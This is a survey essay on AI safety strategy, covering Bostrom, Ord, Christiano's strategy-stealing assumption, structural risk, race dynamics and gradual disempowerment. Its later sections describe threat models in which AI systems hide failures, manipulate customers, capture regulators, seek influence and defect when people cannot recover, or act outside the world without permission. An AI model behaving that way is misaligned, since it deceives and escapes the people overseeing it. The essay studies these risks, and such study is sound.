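Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) ends with a more general argument about timing. According to *Superintelligence 29*, the last post of the online reading group on the book, Bostrom treats a discovery as a way of making information arrive earlier. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, an earlier answer is worth little, and later people or machines will probably be better equipped to find it. He quotes a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, shows that its winner could have done something important but didn't. Answers to other questions, including how to make AI safe, lose much of their value if they come late. He therefore advises people to leave the questions that can wait and work on the urgent ones.

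Poverty and injustice are not timeless in this sense. People who stay poor for fifty years are harmed by the delay, while nothing is lost if a theorem is proved fifty years later. One participant in the reading group made a similar point, agreeing with Bostrom in general but adding that neglected diseases also deserved more research. Another objected that philosophy could not wait at all, because the hardest questions in the book were about what people should value.

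The same reasoning about timing can count against early work on alignment. The post quotes Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, who compared preventing AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars. He thought nobody could work productively on a problem that might be hundreds of years away, and he worried more about jobs. So a planner needs to know which problem will arrive first, and Ng and Bostrom disagreed about that. Ng's timescale now looks too long, because by 2026 developers were restricting models that could break into well-defended computer systems.

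In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord presented the most hopeful version of the idea that some questions can be put off. *What is existential security*, a collection of quotations from the book with commentary, lists his three stages for humanity: reach a place of safety, reflect on what to do next, and then achieve our potential. Reaching safety is very demanding because even a low risk leads to disaster if it continues for long enough. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Ord's first stage therefore requires people to lower the risk and keep it low, whether it comes from AI, engineered diseases or war.

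Ord calls the middle stage the long reflection. *For A Deep Reflection*, a later defence of the idea, opens by saying that humanity would then "have room to breathe". People would take their time to work out what they want before making any great and irreversible change, such as settling other galaxies. Ord guessed that this would be worth spending centuries on, while most of life went on as usual. Unlike CEV, in which a machine predicts the result of human reflection, Ord's plan has people do the reflecting themselves. Some of his readers wondered why the reflection should take so long if an aligned superintelligence could help.

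In *The Long Reflection*, an extract from his book, Ord (2020) describes persecution and the suffering of animals in the meat industry as blights that must end, and that we can end "if we survive". He praises the people who have worked for a more just world and hopes the present generation will do the same. He still puts survival first, because an extinct society cannot correct its wrongs.

The idea of the long reflection came from MacAskill, who later warned against leaving every problem to superintelligence. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes him as imagining a state in which the risk of extinction has fallen to "basically zero". Critics doubt that anyone could reach that state without first making the choices that were meant to be left to the reflection. For instance, a world government strong enough to prevent every catastrophe might also stop people from changing course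 later. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* cites Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson for objections of this kind. If reducing risk and keeping options open conflict throughout, safety and reflection cannot be separate stages.

### Why a small cut in risk might outweigh everything else

Even if social questions could wait, planners would need a reason to rank safety so far above other goals. Many found one in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a short paper about what humanity loses by developing technology slowly.

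Bostrom first estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, so if ten billion people could live around each, it could hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. A century contains about three billion seconds, so more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster. If computers could run human minds, he estimates the loss at about 10<sup>29</sup> possible lives per second.

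This looks like a case for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Suppose that humanity has a probability *p* of ever settling the stars and that they will stay usable for *T* years. The expected value of the future is then roughly proportional to *p* × *T*. A delay of *d* years costs *p* × *d*, while raising the probability by a small amount Δ*p* gains Δ*p* × *T*. The two are equal when

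*d* = Δ*p* × *T* / *p*.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years and the reduction in risk, Δ*p*, is one percentage point, then the delay worth accepting, *d*, is at least ten million years, since *p* cannot be more than one. Bostrom simplifies the advice for utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

"Astronomical Waste" compares safety with speed and says little about fairness. But the same arithmetic applies to any temporary harm, because even a century of gross inequality is short compared with a billion years. It doesn't apply to permanent harms, and a world dictatorship that never ended could count as an existential catastrophe. The paper therefore gives a utilitarian reason to put survival ahead of a fairer century, but no reason to put preventing misaligned AI ahead of preventing a political failure that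 might become permanent. A government reform that lowered existential risk by one percentage point would be worth as much as an alignment method that did the same.

The result also depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom considers a "person-affecting" view, on which people have obligations mainly to those alive now and those who will exist anyway. On this view, the main loss from extinction would be about 40 years of life, on average, for each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He judges this a large disaster, but one of roughly the same size as world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who holds this view would treat extinction risk as very important but not as a reason to set everything else aside.

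Bostrom adds that some people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy the far future, perhaps because medicine stops ageing. He thinks it unwise to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. These people too would have an enormous amount to lose from extinction, but they would also need quick progress, because they could die of old age while others make the technology safe. On this view, planners have to balance safety against speed.

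Bostrom favored delay elsewhere, but in his other paper of 2003 he concluded that people should develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that if advanced nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive the danger of its use in war or terrorism and then the danger of superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first, humanity may face only the second danger, because he thought superintelligence could remove the first. This is the argument for leaving economic and social questions until later, applied to other catastrophes. The hope that AI will solve later problems can therefore become a reason to hurry.

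### The strategy-stealing assumption

People who wait need to keep enough influence to act when the time comes. Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment many researchers had adopted, gave a reason to expect that they will. His AI Alignment Forum post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) builds on an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor.

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then the AI and the groups are all in the same position, and each should expect to end up with the same share. Together, the humans should therefore expect to keep 99 per cent.

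The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if it is useful for many different goals, as money usually is and a machine that can make only paperclips is not. People need flexible influence because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from a proof in game theory. In some games an extra move can never hurt, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. The two players can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy.

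Solving alignment matters here because people would need equally capable AI working for them to copy an unaligned AI's strategy. If an unaligned AI got rich by designing better factories, people with aligned AI could do the same and keep the profits, and so keep roughly the share of influence they started with. They could then take their time deciding about economics, ethics and the far future.

Christiano did not claim to have proved this. He listed eleven ways it could fail, beginning with the possibility that alignment is too difficult. Several others would remain even if people solved alignment:

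- **Fragile bodies.** An AI might threaten to release a plague, and people could not make the same threat against a machine.
- **Persuasion.** An AI might talk people out of their values, or human values might drift over generations.
- **Threats in bargaining.** A small group that is willing to destroy everything might demand far more than its share.
- **Coordination.** AI systems with simple goals might find it easier to work together than people do.
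- **Other priorities.** People also want to spend their resources on living well now.

A small calculation shows how the last problem could arise. If people invested only a tenth of their 99 per cent in the long-run future while the AI invested all of its 1 per cent, the AI would account for about 9 per cent of the total investment. Christiano thought an AI might gain a one-time advantage this way, after which people could still copy its strategies.

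Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum, objected that a one-time loss could still waste much of the universe's potential value. Christiano wanted aligned AI both to respect its users' wishes and to compete with unaligned AI, and Dai saw a conflict between these goals. Users make mistakes, and an AI that respects those mistakes may lose to one without that constraint. Christiano answered that he had in mind broad wishes, such as an instruction to make money for the user and leave the user in control of it. He conceded that people might also hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, and he thought this danger probably belonged on his list.

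The strategy-stealing assumption has a more basic limit as a defence of waiting, because it concerns only how influence is split between humans as a whole and unaligned AI. If one company held most of the human share at the start, it would still hold it at the end, even if every group copied every strategy perfectly. Someone with no capable AI could copy very little. So strategy-stealing might keep humanity in charge while leaving most people with no more power than before, or less. It also does not address the worry that people could gradually lose influence to AI systems that do as they are told.

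### Unimportant, less urgent, or easier later

People who want to postpone social questions may think that they hardly matter, that other work has to come first, or that the answers will be easier to find later. Most of the writers who argued for waiting hold only one or two of these views.

Hardly any of these writers considers economic and social questions unimportant. "Astronomical Waste" comes closest, but its argument applies only for utilitarians and only to temporary harms. Bostrom's remark about sharing vast gains suggests that the exact division is unimportant as long as everyone gets enough. But his point is about comfort, and someone with a long and pleasant life may still have no say in how they are governed. In his extract, Ord rejects any suggestion that injustice is trivial.

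The claim that social questions are less urgent comes mainly from Yudkowsky in 2004 and from Ord. Yudkowsky argues that a designer who has not solved the technical problem cannot put any social ideal into effect. Ord argues that survival keeps every later improvement possible. Shah and colleagues rely on a similar judgement when they expect structural harms to develop slowly. Someone who holds this view can still care intensely about inequality, but would have to change plans if a social problem became permanent before anyone had solved alignment.

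Bostrom argues, in his 2003 paper on ethics and in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, that the answers will be easier to find later. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for drug discovery. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for techniques that reshape people's preferences, which they expect to arrive late, though they would still like a few people to become experts in them. Bostrom's claim is strongest where the obstacle is ignorance, and much weaker where people already know what would help but powerful groups oppose it, since those groups may also control the AI.

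In Christiano's view, if people solve alignment and can copy what their rivals do, they can put off deciding what they want. This gives them a reason to protect their influence in the meantime, including from one another. In an interview with Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP, he said he thought most often about alignment but granted that AI could go badly in other ways.

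## The objection that incentives and competition cause harm nobody intends

The argument for waiting assumes that people can get through the next stage safely if they stop misaligned machines and malicious users. In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe described how disaster could still result when competent people with ordinary motives use technology that works as its designers intended, because the technology changes what each of them stands to gain or lose. Researchers now call this structural risk.

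### The last step in a causal chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that analysts who sort harms into accidents and misuse tend to examine only the last step in a chain of causes, which is the person who misused the tool or the system that misbehaved. Their remedies address that step too: ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. But the chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than to ask who set off the snow.

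Their historical example is the role of railways in the outbreak of the First World War. European armies mobilised by train, and the timetables interlocked so closely that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A government that waited to find out what its neighbour intended might face a full army before its own had left barracks. On this account, governments that were mostly trying to defend themselves and were unsure of one another's plans brought about a war on a scale that few of them wanted, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example is better as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof of it.

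The second case is about nuclear deterrence, which depends on a country keeping enough weapons safe to strike back after an attack. Submarines and mobile missiles are safe mainly because they are hard to find. AI that could track them from sensor data would put these second-strike forces at risk. In a crisis, a government that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to escalate first, even if it only wants to protect itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems, although AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how plausible this was. They saw a similar danger in computer networks, where states may break into one another's systems early if AI helps attackers more than defenders.

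In both of these cases a technology changes people's incentives, but existing incentives also affect how people build and use AI. In the third and best documented case, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better vision software would not have saved the victim, and studying only the software would not have revealed why the brake was off.

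### If one person had acted differently

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument suggests asking whether the risk would remain if one person or one system behaved differently. If a lone terrorist gives up a plan to use AI to build a weapon, the risk from that plan disappears. But if one government in 1914 had adopted a more flexible timetable, its neighbours would still have had to mobilise all at once, and most of the danger would have remained.

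The Uber case is harder to classify. If the engineers had left emergency braking on, the pedestrian would probably have lived. DeepMind's safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, sets structural risks aside and does not count a harm as structural if changing one system's safety controls would have prevented it. By that definition, this death was not structural. But a more cautious team would have had the same chief executive and the same competitors, and might have lost its funding to a bolder team. The risk of crashes like this one was therefore at least partly structural. The test gives a clear answer only once its user decides whether to apply it to a single event or to a continuing risk, and planners usually need to know about the continuing risk.

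### A race between two developers

A simple game shows how competition can lead two well-meaning developers to a result that neither wants. Developers A and B each choose between testing a new AI system carefully and racing to release it. The points are illustrative and stand for everything a developer cares about, including profit, influence and safety. In each cell, A's points come first.

| | B is careful | B races |
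|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A and B each choose whether to be careful or to race. If B is careful, A gets 3 points for being careful and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 point for being careful and 2 for racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 3 points they would each get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

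Neither developer is malicious, and both AI systems may be doing exactly what their developers want. But the developers have skipped tests that might have revealed a dangerous flaw. Racing can therefore lead to misalignment or misuse later, even when there was none at the start.

Suppose a new head of A insists on being careful. A's score falls to 1, while B still races and now gets 4. A's caution might remove a good part of the danger if there were only two developers, but it would remove very little if there were twenty, especially if A's customers moved to the developers that were still racing.

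A rule that applies to everyone works better. If a regulator fines each developer 1.5 points for racing, a lone racer gets 2.5 points instead of 4, and two racers get 0.5 each instead of 2. Each developer then does better by being careful, whatever the other does. But if only A's country imposes the fine, A will be careful and B will race. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the same point about international competition. Legislatures and courts can set rules for everyone within a country, but no authority can do this for all countries. They cited Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons carried serious accident risks. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from their speed.

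AI companies also say that competition constrains them. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. These statements are evidence of how the companies see the race, but they also suit companies that want to keep going, and they don't show what competitors would have done if Anthropic had paused.

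### When competition does not lead to a race

Competition does not always make products less safe. Car buyers will pay for good brakes because their own safety depends on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that legal liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can all change the result. The problem is worse when the harm falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated sexual images made without the consent of the people shown. The victims suffer much of the harm, so the company that made the tool has less reason to prevent it. Incentives to prevent harm are also weak when it is spread across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace.

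Developers may also be more careful if they expect to meet again. Suppose that A and B play the game above repeatedly, and each stays careful until the other races, after which both race for good. If there is an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, a developer who stays careful can expect 15 points in all. One who races at once gets 4 points in the first round and can expect 8 more, for a total of 12. With these payoffs, being careful is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least one half.

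Competing developers can keep to a slower pace only if each can see what the other is doing and the race has no final winner. A developer that believes the first superintelligence will settle everything has no later rounds to worry about. The economists Fudenberg and Koh studied a more realistic race, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they found that firms can go on racing forever when the risk is low but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

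Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They paired 338 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also increased the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

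Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and a player's general willingness to take risks did not predict unsafe choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than those in the lead, but this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

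The experiment was about private risk, whereas a real AI disaster would also harm outsiders, and its participants were not running AI companies. Its main exploratory finding still matters for the counterfactual test because, if developers respond to each other as these players did, one developer's caution could make its competitors more cautious too. The one-round game rules out this effect. Experts differ on how easily it could happen. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one expert expected stronger pressure than in the car and chemical industries because the winner might take everything. The study also quotes the view that the industry could make the race less intense with some very easy measures.

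### Krueger's attack on "accident versus misuse"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) wrote that most of the existential risk from AI was structural, "like climate change". If a race between developers ends in disaster, he thinks "accident" is too lenient a word, because it suggests that nobody could have predicted the outcome, when the developers should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests a villain who wanted to destroy the world, and almost nobody wants that. Krueger thinks most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

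The neuroscientist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended a distinction between AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on and AI that does so because they wanted it to. He found that newcomers often assumed he meant the deliberate case, even after he had explained many times that he did not. Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident". A developer that releases a system knowing it might kill people has chosen to take that risk, even though it has not chosen their deaths.

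Rohin Shah, who two years later was first author on the DeepMind plan, replied that people do blame companies for accidents. They call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. Shah thought that "structural" removes blame instead, because it suggests that the problem was in the system and nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger called this a good point and accepted that there could be a rhetorical case against "structural". He still thought that the word often described reality better, and he worried that talk of accidents would lead people to ask developers to be more careful while ignoring the incentives that make them less careful.

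Shah has the stronger argument about the word "accident". Amodei and colleagues defined accidents in 2016 as unintended and harmful behaviour, which can include harm that someone foresaw and failed to prevent. Krueger thought the distinction between accidents and misuse had probably been a useful simplification in their paper. But he mainly objected to treating the two as the only possibilities, and Byrnes agreed with him on that. Byrnes gave the example of a war in which two countries each tell their AI systems to win, and the fighting kills everyone. The systems did what the generals asked, so this was not an accident in Byrnes's sense, and he did not necessarily want to call either side a bad actor. A plan that covers only misaligned AI and misuse would do little to prevent such a war.

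### Many people directing many systems

Krueger had already worked on such cases with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) observed that most technical research on catastrophic AI risk was about one person, or one united organisation, directing one AI system. They expected this situation to be brief, because once someone can direct a powerful system effectively, other people will want a share in controlling it, its makers can earn money by selling copies, and competitors will try to build their own. Many people will then be directing many systems, and a method that keeps each system obedient to its owner may not keep the systems safe collectively.

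In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, one research group runs a powerful AI system that lacks a key ability, and another publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The first group's system finds the algorithm, uses it and becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. Neither group built the dangerous combination alone, and neither checked what the two pieces would do together. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that go on emitting carbon because it benefits each of them locally. The comparison is not exact, since the first group could have prevented the disaster by restricting what its system could adopt. But any other groups running similar systems would have to take the same precaution.

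Critch and Krueger also set out the case for leaving such problems to politics, which is that people have coordinated over technology before. Scientists discovered in 1973 that chemicals called CFCs damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had signed the Montreal Protocol to ban their production. As evidence against this case, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden disturbance in the American stock market that they attribute to competing traders' algorithms. They do not predict which example the future will resemble more, and they recommend technical work on the problem before the world becomes unstable enough to need it.

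One of their proposals is to make AI systems easier for several parties to control together. Developers race partly because they want to decide how people first use a powerful technology, so they would have less reason to race if they expected to share in that decision. In the game above, a lone racer would then get fewer than 4 points. If that payoff fell below 3, two careful developers would have no reason to start racing. But a developer who expected the other to race would still do better by racing too, so the two would also have to trust each other. Critch and Krueger warn that companies could use shared control to collude against the public, and that if companies came to depend on one another, one company's failure could spread to the rest.

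Critch took the idea further in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He compares some social processes to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave the group. He thinks races between AI companies can work the same way, so that shutting down or aligning one company's system does not change where the industry is heading.

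Critch also imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons and are ready to retaliate with full force. One country's system reports an attack that has not happened, and the war that follows kills everyone. Having a person make the final decision does not help if that person believes the false report and follows orders. Engineers could lower the risk by building a more accurate detector, and diplomats could lower it by making the two countries less dependent on threats. He concludes that an event can be both an accident and the result of a structural problem.

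### Barak's "hot mess"

A disaster could also come from several failures, none of them catastrophic alone. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, calls this a "hot mess" in his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He lists the familiar dangers of misuse, loss of control and concentrated power, along with a shift in world power towards authoritarian states. But he guesses that if the arrival of very capable AI goes badly, the most likely explanation will be a combination of problems. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, he compares this to the First World War, which no participant intended to become a four-year global conflict.

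He gives one possible sequence:

1. People lose their jobs and blame AI, rightly or wrongly, and public opinion turns against it.
2. Companies build data centres more slowly, computing power runs short, and AI companies reserve it for their most profitable customers. Inequality grows.
3. Terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic.
4. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models. The best systems now work only on AI research and national security.
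5. Rumours spread about what these secret systems can do, helped by one or two cases in which a misaligned model acted in the outside world without permission.
6. China stops sharing its models and begins a secret programme of its own.
7. One side comes to believe that it has a large but temporary lead, and is tempted to strike first.

This sequence contains both misuse and misalignment, but neither is severe enough alone to be the catastrophe planners usually prepare for. Better safeguards might have prevented the terrorist attack, and a calmer government might have responded to it differently. Barak thinks technical safety work would help here too, because reliable systems make the world more predictable. His scenario is therefore a reason to keep the usual defences and also consider how governments and the public will react to smaller failures.

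Barak's guess about how likely the "hot mess" scenario is provides weaker evidence than the scenario itself. He describes the hot mess as a catch-all that combines "none of the above" and "all of the above". A category that broad will seem likely to almost anyone, since most historical disasters have several causes. He also considers himself an optimist and thinks AI will more likely than not turn out very well.

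### Is "structural" too vague to be useful?

If almost any disaster has structural causes, the term may not help anyone decide what to do. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a January 2022 essay written with help from the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, tries to address this problem. It recommends treating structure mainly as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than as a separate category of risks. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but a planner can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much changing them would reduce it. Krueger recommended the essay as a good introduction, but in the same post he called the large majority of existential risk from AI structural, which is the kind of claim the essay warns against.

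A co-author of the essay later doubted the whole approach, writing in a comment that the term now seemed mostly to add "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". When something goes wrong, the cause may be bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. People could call a disaster structural when it is mostly due to incentives, but nobody has said what "mostly" means.

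Another comment on the essay suggested borrowing a scale from law. It runs from intent, through oblique intent (side effects the person knew would happen), recklessness (a known risk of harm) and negligence (a risk the person should have known about), to accidents nobody could have been expected to foresee. This is more exact than "accident versus misuse", and it answers Krueger's complaint about blame, because a developer who races while knowing that it could end in disaster is reckless. But the scale measures how much each person is to blame, so it does not explain why a more careful developer might lose to a reckless one, or how to prevent that.

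The vagueness is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure structural risk or give it a fixed share of a research budget, and Shah and colleagues have a point when they say that each structural problem tends to need its own solution. But the vagueness matters less once someone has identified a particular incentive. The engineers at Uber feared losing their jobs if their car looked too cautious, and a law requiring emergency braking on every company's test cars would have removed much of the advantage of switching it off. For problems between countries, Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what an agreement would require: a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, technical means of monitoring them, and enough political power to punish anyone who crosses them. They advised starting on this while the world was relatively calm, because in a crisis governments would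 have to argue about how to negotiate as well as what to do.

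## The objection that people could lose influence while AI does as it is told

Most of the structural risks that Critch, Barak and others describe end in an event everyone would notice, such as a war. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, including David Krueger, describes a disaster that might have no such event. It argues that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over their work, even without a sudden jump in what AI can do or any system plotting against its makers. Kulveit and colleagues would call a permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe.

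### Why institutions serve people

Companies and governments treat people reasonably well partly because laws and voters make them, and partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Even a religion or a fashion needs living people to pass it on. Because they are needed, people can object by quitting, striking, refusing orders or spending their money elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this need and much of the protection it gives people.

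In the economy, the process could begin with an insurance company that buys an AI system to handle claims. The system does what the managers ask and costs far less than the staff. A rival that keeps its staff has to charge more, and loses customers until it buys a similar system. Later the managers notice that human reviewers slow the system down without improving its decisions, so they remove the reviewers too. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect such changes to start with a firm's junior jobs and move up. The firm stops hiring juniors, then dismisses the ones it has, and eventually its board may decide that AI runs the company better than the chief executive does. People who lose their wages also lose much of their say in what the economy produces, because they have less to spend. Companies can still sell to one another, to governments and to rich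 owners.

New weapons have sometimes changed how much governments need ordinary people. Drago and Laine take an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 study by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron was common enough to arm large armies of foot soldiers, after which power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. AI could reverse that change. A government with automated offices and an automated army would need few clerks or soldiers, and an obedient machine would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Politicians might still formally make the decisions while AI systems advised them on which laws to pass, drafted the laws and applied them. A state that insisted on human officials could fall behind its neighbours.

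The argument about culture is less familiar. Customs that led people to starve or stop working have tended to disappear, because the groups that adopted them died out or fell behind. If AI does the work, a group could adopt beliefs that are bad for people and still prosper. AI would also produce much of what people read, watch and listen to. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests the change could begin while people are still working. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, a growing share of the culture will also reflect those values less well.

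These losses reinforce one another. Today people can use strikes to oppose bad laws and their votes to restrain bad employers. Workers who have lost their jobs cannot strike, and they have less money to support campaigns and newspapers. A government that no longer depends on them has less reason to tax AI companies for their benefit. Few people will object if most have come to see human control as old-fashioned.

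People can hand over a task without losing influence if they can still change course when they dislike the results. A city council that lets software time the traffic lights, for example, keeps its influence as long as it can change the software's goals or go back to the old system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems at all.

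### How Christiano's scenario differs

*What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, had already described a gradual loss of control, but with a different cause. Christiano began by noting that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. The same method can't help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether he is right.

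Machine learning makes people much better at reaching measurable goals, so those goals begin to displace the others. A police force that judges its AI by the number of complaints may end up with a system that hides its failures and suppresses complaints. A company that asks its AI for profit may get a system that manipulates customers and captures regulators. For a while people notice and choose better measures, but eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for them to correct. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but they may never agree on when it happened.

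The second half of Christiano's essay describes systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as doing so earns them more influence. When a war or natural disaster leaves people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation, the systems stop cooperating.

Christiano presents both halves as the result of a failure to solve intent alignment. His police AI pursues a number that its makers never cared about. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, a police AI could do exactly what the interior ministry wants, and the problem is that the ministry no longer needs the public's goodwill. Better training could fix the first problem, but in the second case it would only make the police AI more efficient.

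### States that live on oil

Drago and Laine use states that depend on oil or minerals to explain why a government might stop caring about its citizens. Economists have found that countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern they call the resource curse. One cause is that a ruler whose money comes from natural resources gains little by building schools. Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for the same incentive in governments and companies that get their money from AI. They expect it to be stronger than the resource curse, because oil runs out and people are needed to extract it.

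A strike shows the influence people would lose. If wages supply 80 per cent of a government's revenue, through taxes on pay and on what workers buy, a strike by half the workforce costs the government 40 per cent of its revenue, and it has to negotiate quickly. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and wages supply only 10 per cent, the same strike costs 5 per cent, and the government could probably wait until the strikers gave up. The real gap might be wider, because a strike today also closes factories and so reduces the tax on their profits, while automated factories would keep running.

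Governments in rich countries are still a long way from this. Drago and Laine report that in 2022 company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

But oil states differ far more than the word "curse" suggests. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) it processes, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile, at least for Oman, with figures Drago and Laine quote from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell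 from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained extremely poor.

Eibl and Hertog found that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. This suggests that a government can have good reasons to look after people who bring in no revenue. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler with advanced AI could spot nearly every plot and put down an uprising with drones, so the threat would no longer be credible. Their argument therefore depends on armies and surveillance at least as much as on taxes. The history of oil states cannot settle that part, because their rulers all still needed human soldiers.

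### Jones on what alignment leaves unsolved

Adam Jones, who works at the AI safety organisation BlueDot Impact, made a broader case in his essay *Alignment is not all you need*, published shortly before *The Intelligence Curse*. He argues that even if researchers solved alignment and prevented the common kinds of misuse, large problems of coordination, power and economics would remain.

The coordination problem is that developers in a race might not take the time to use the alignment methods they have. One reader objected that any company able to align its AI would certainly do so, since it would otherwise die with everyone else. Jones answered that this depends on what alignment means. Developers have every reason to make a system serve its creators, but a system that serves them well could still be bad for the world.

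The problem of power is that if AI can do most work better than people, whoever controls it controls most of what the world can produce, and could use this to gain lasting military and political dominance. Jones doubts that giving everyone a copy of the best models would help much, because the people with the most computing power could still do the most with them.

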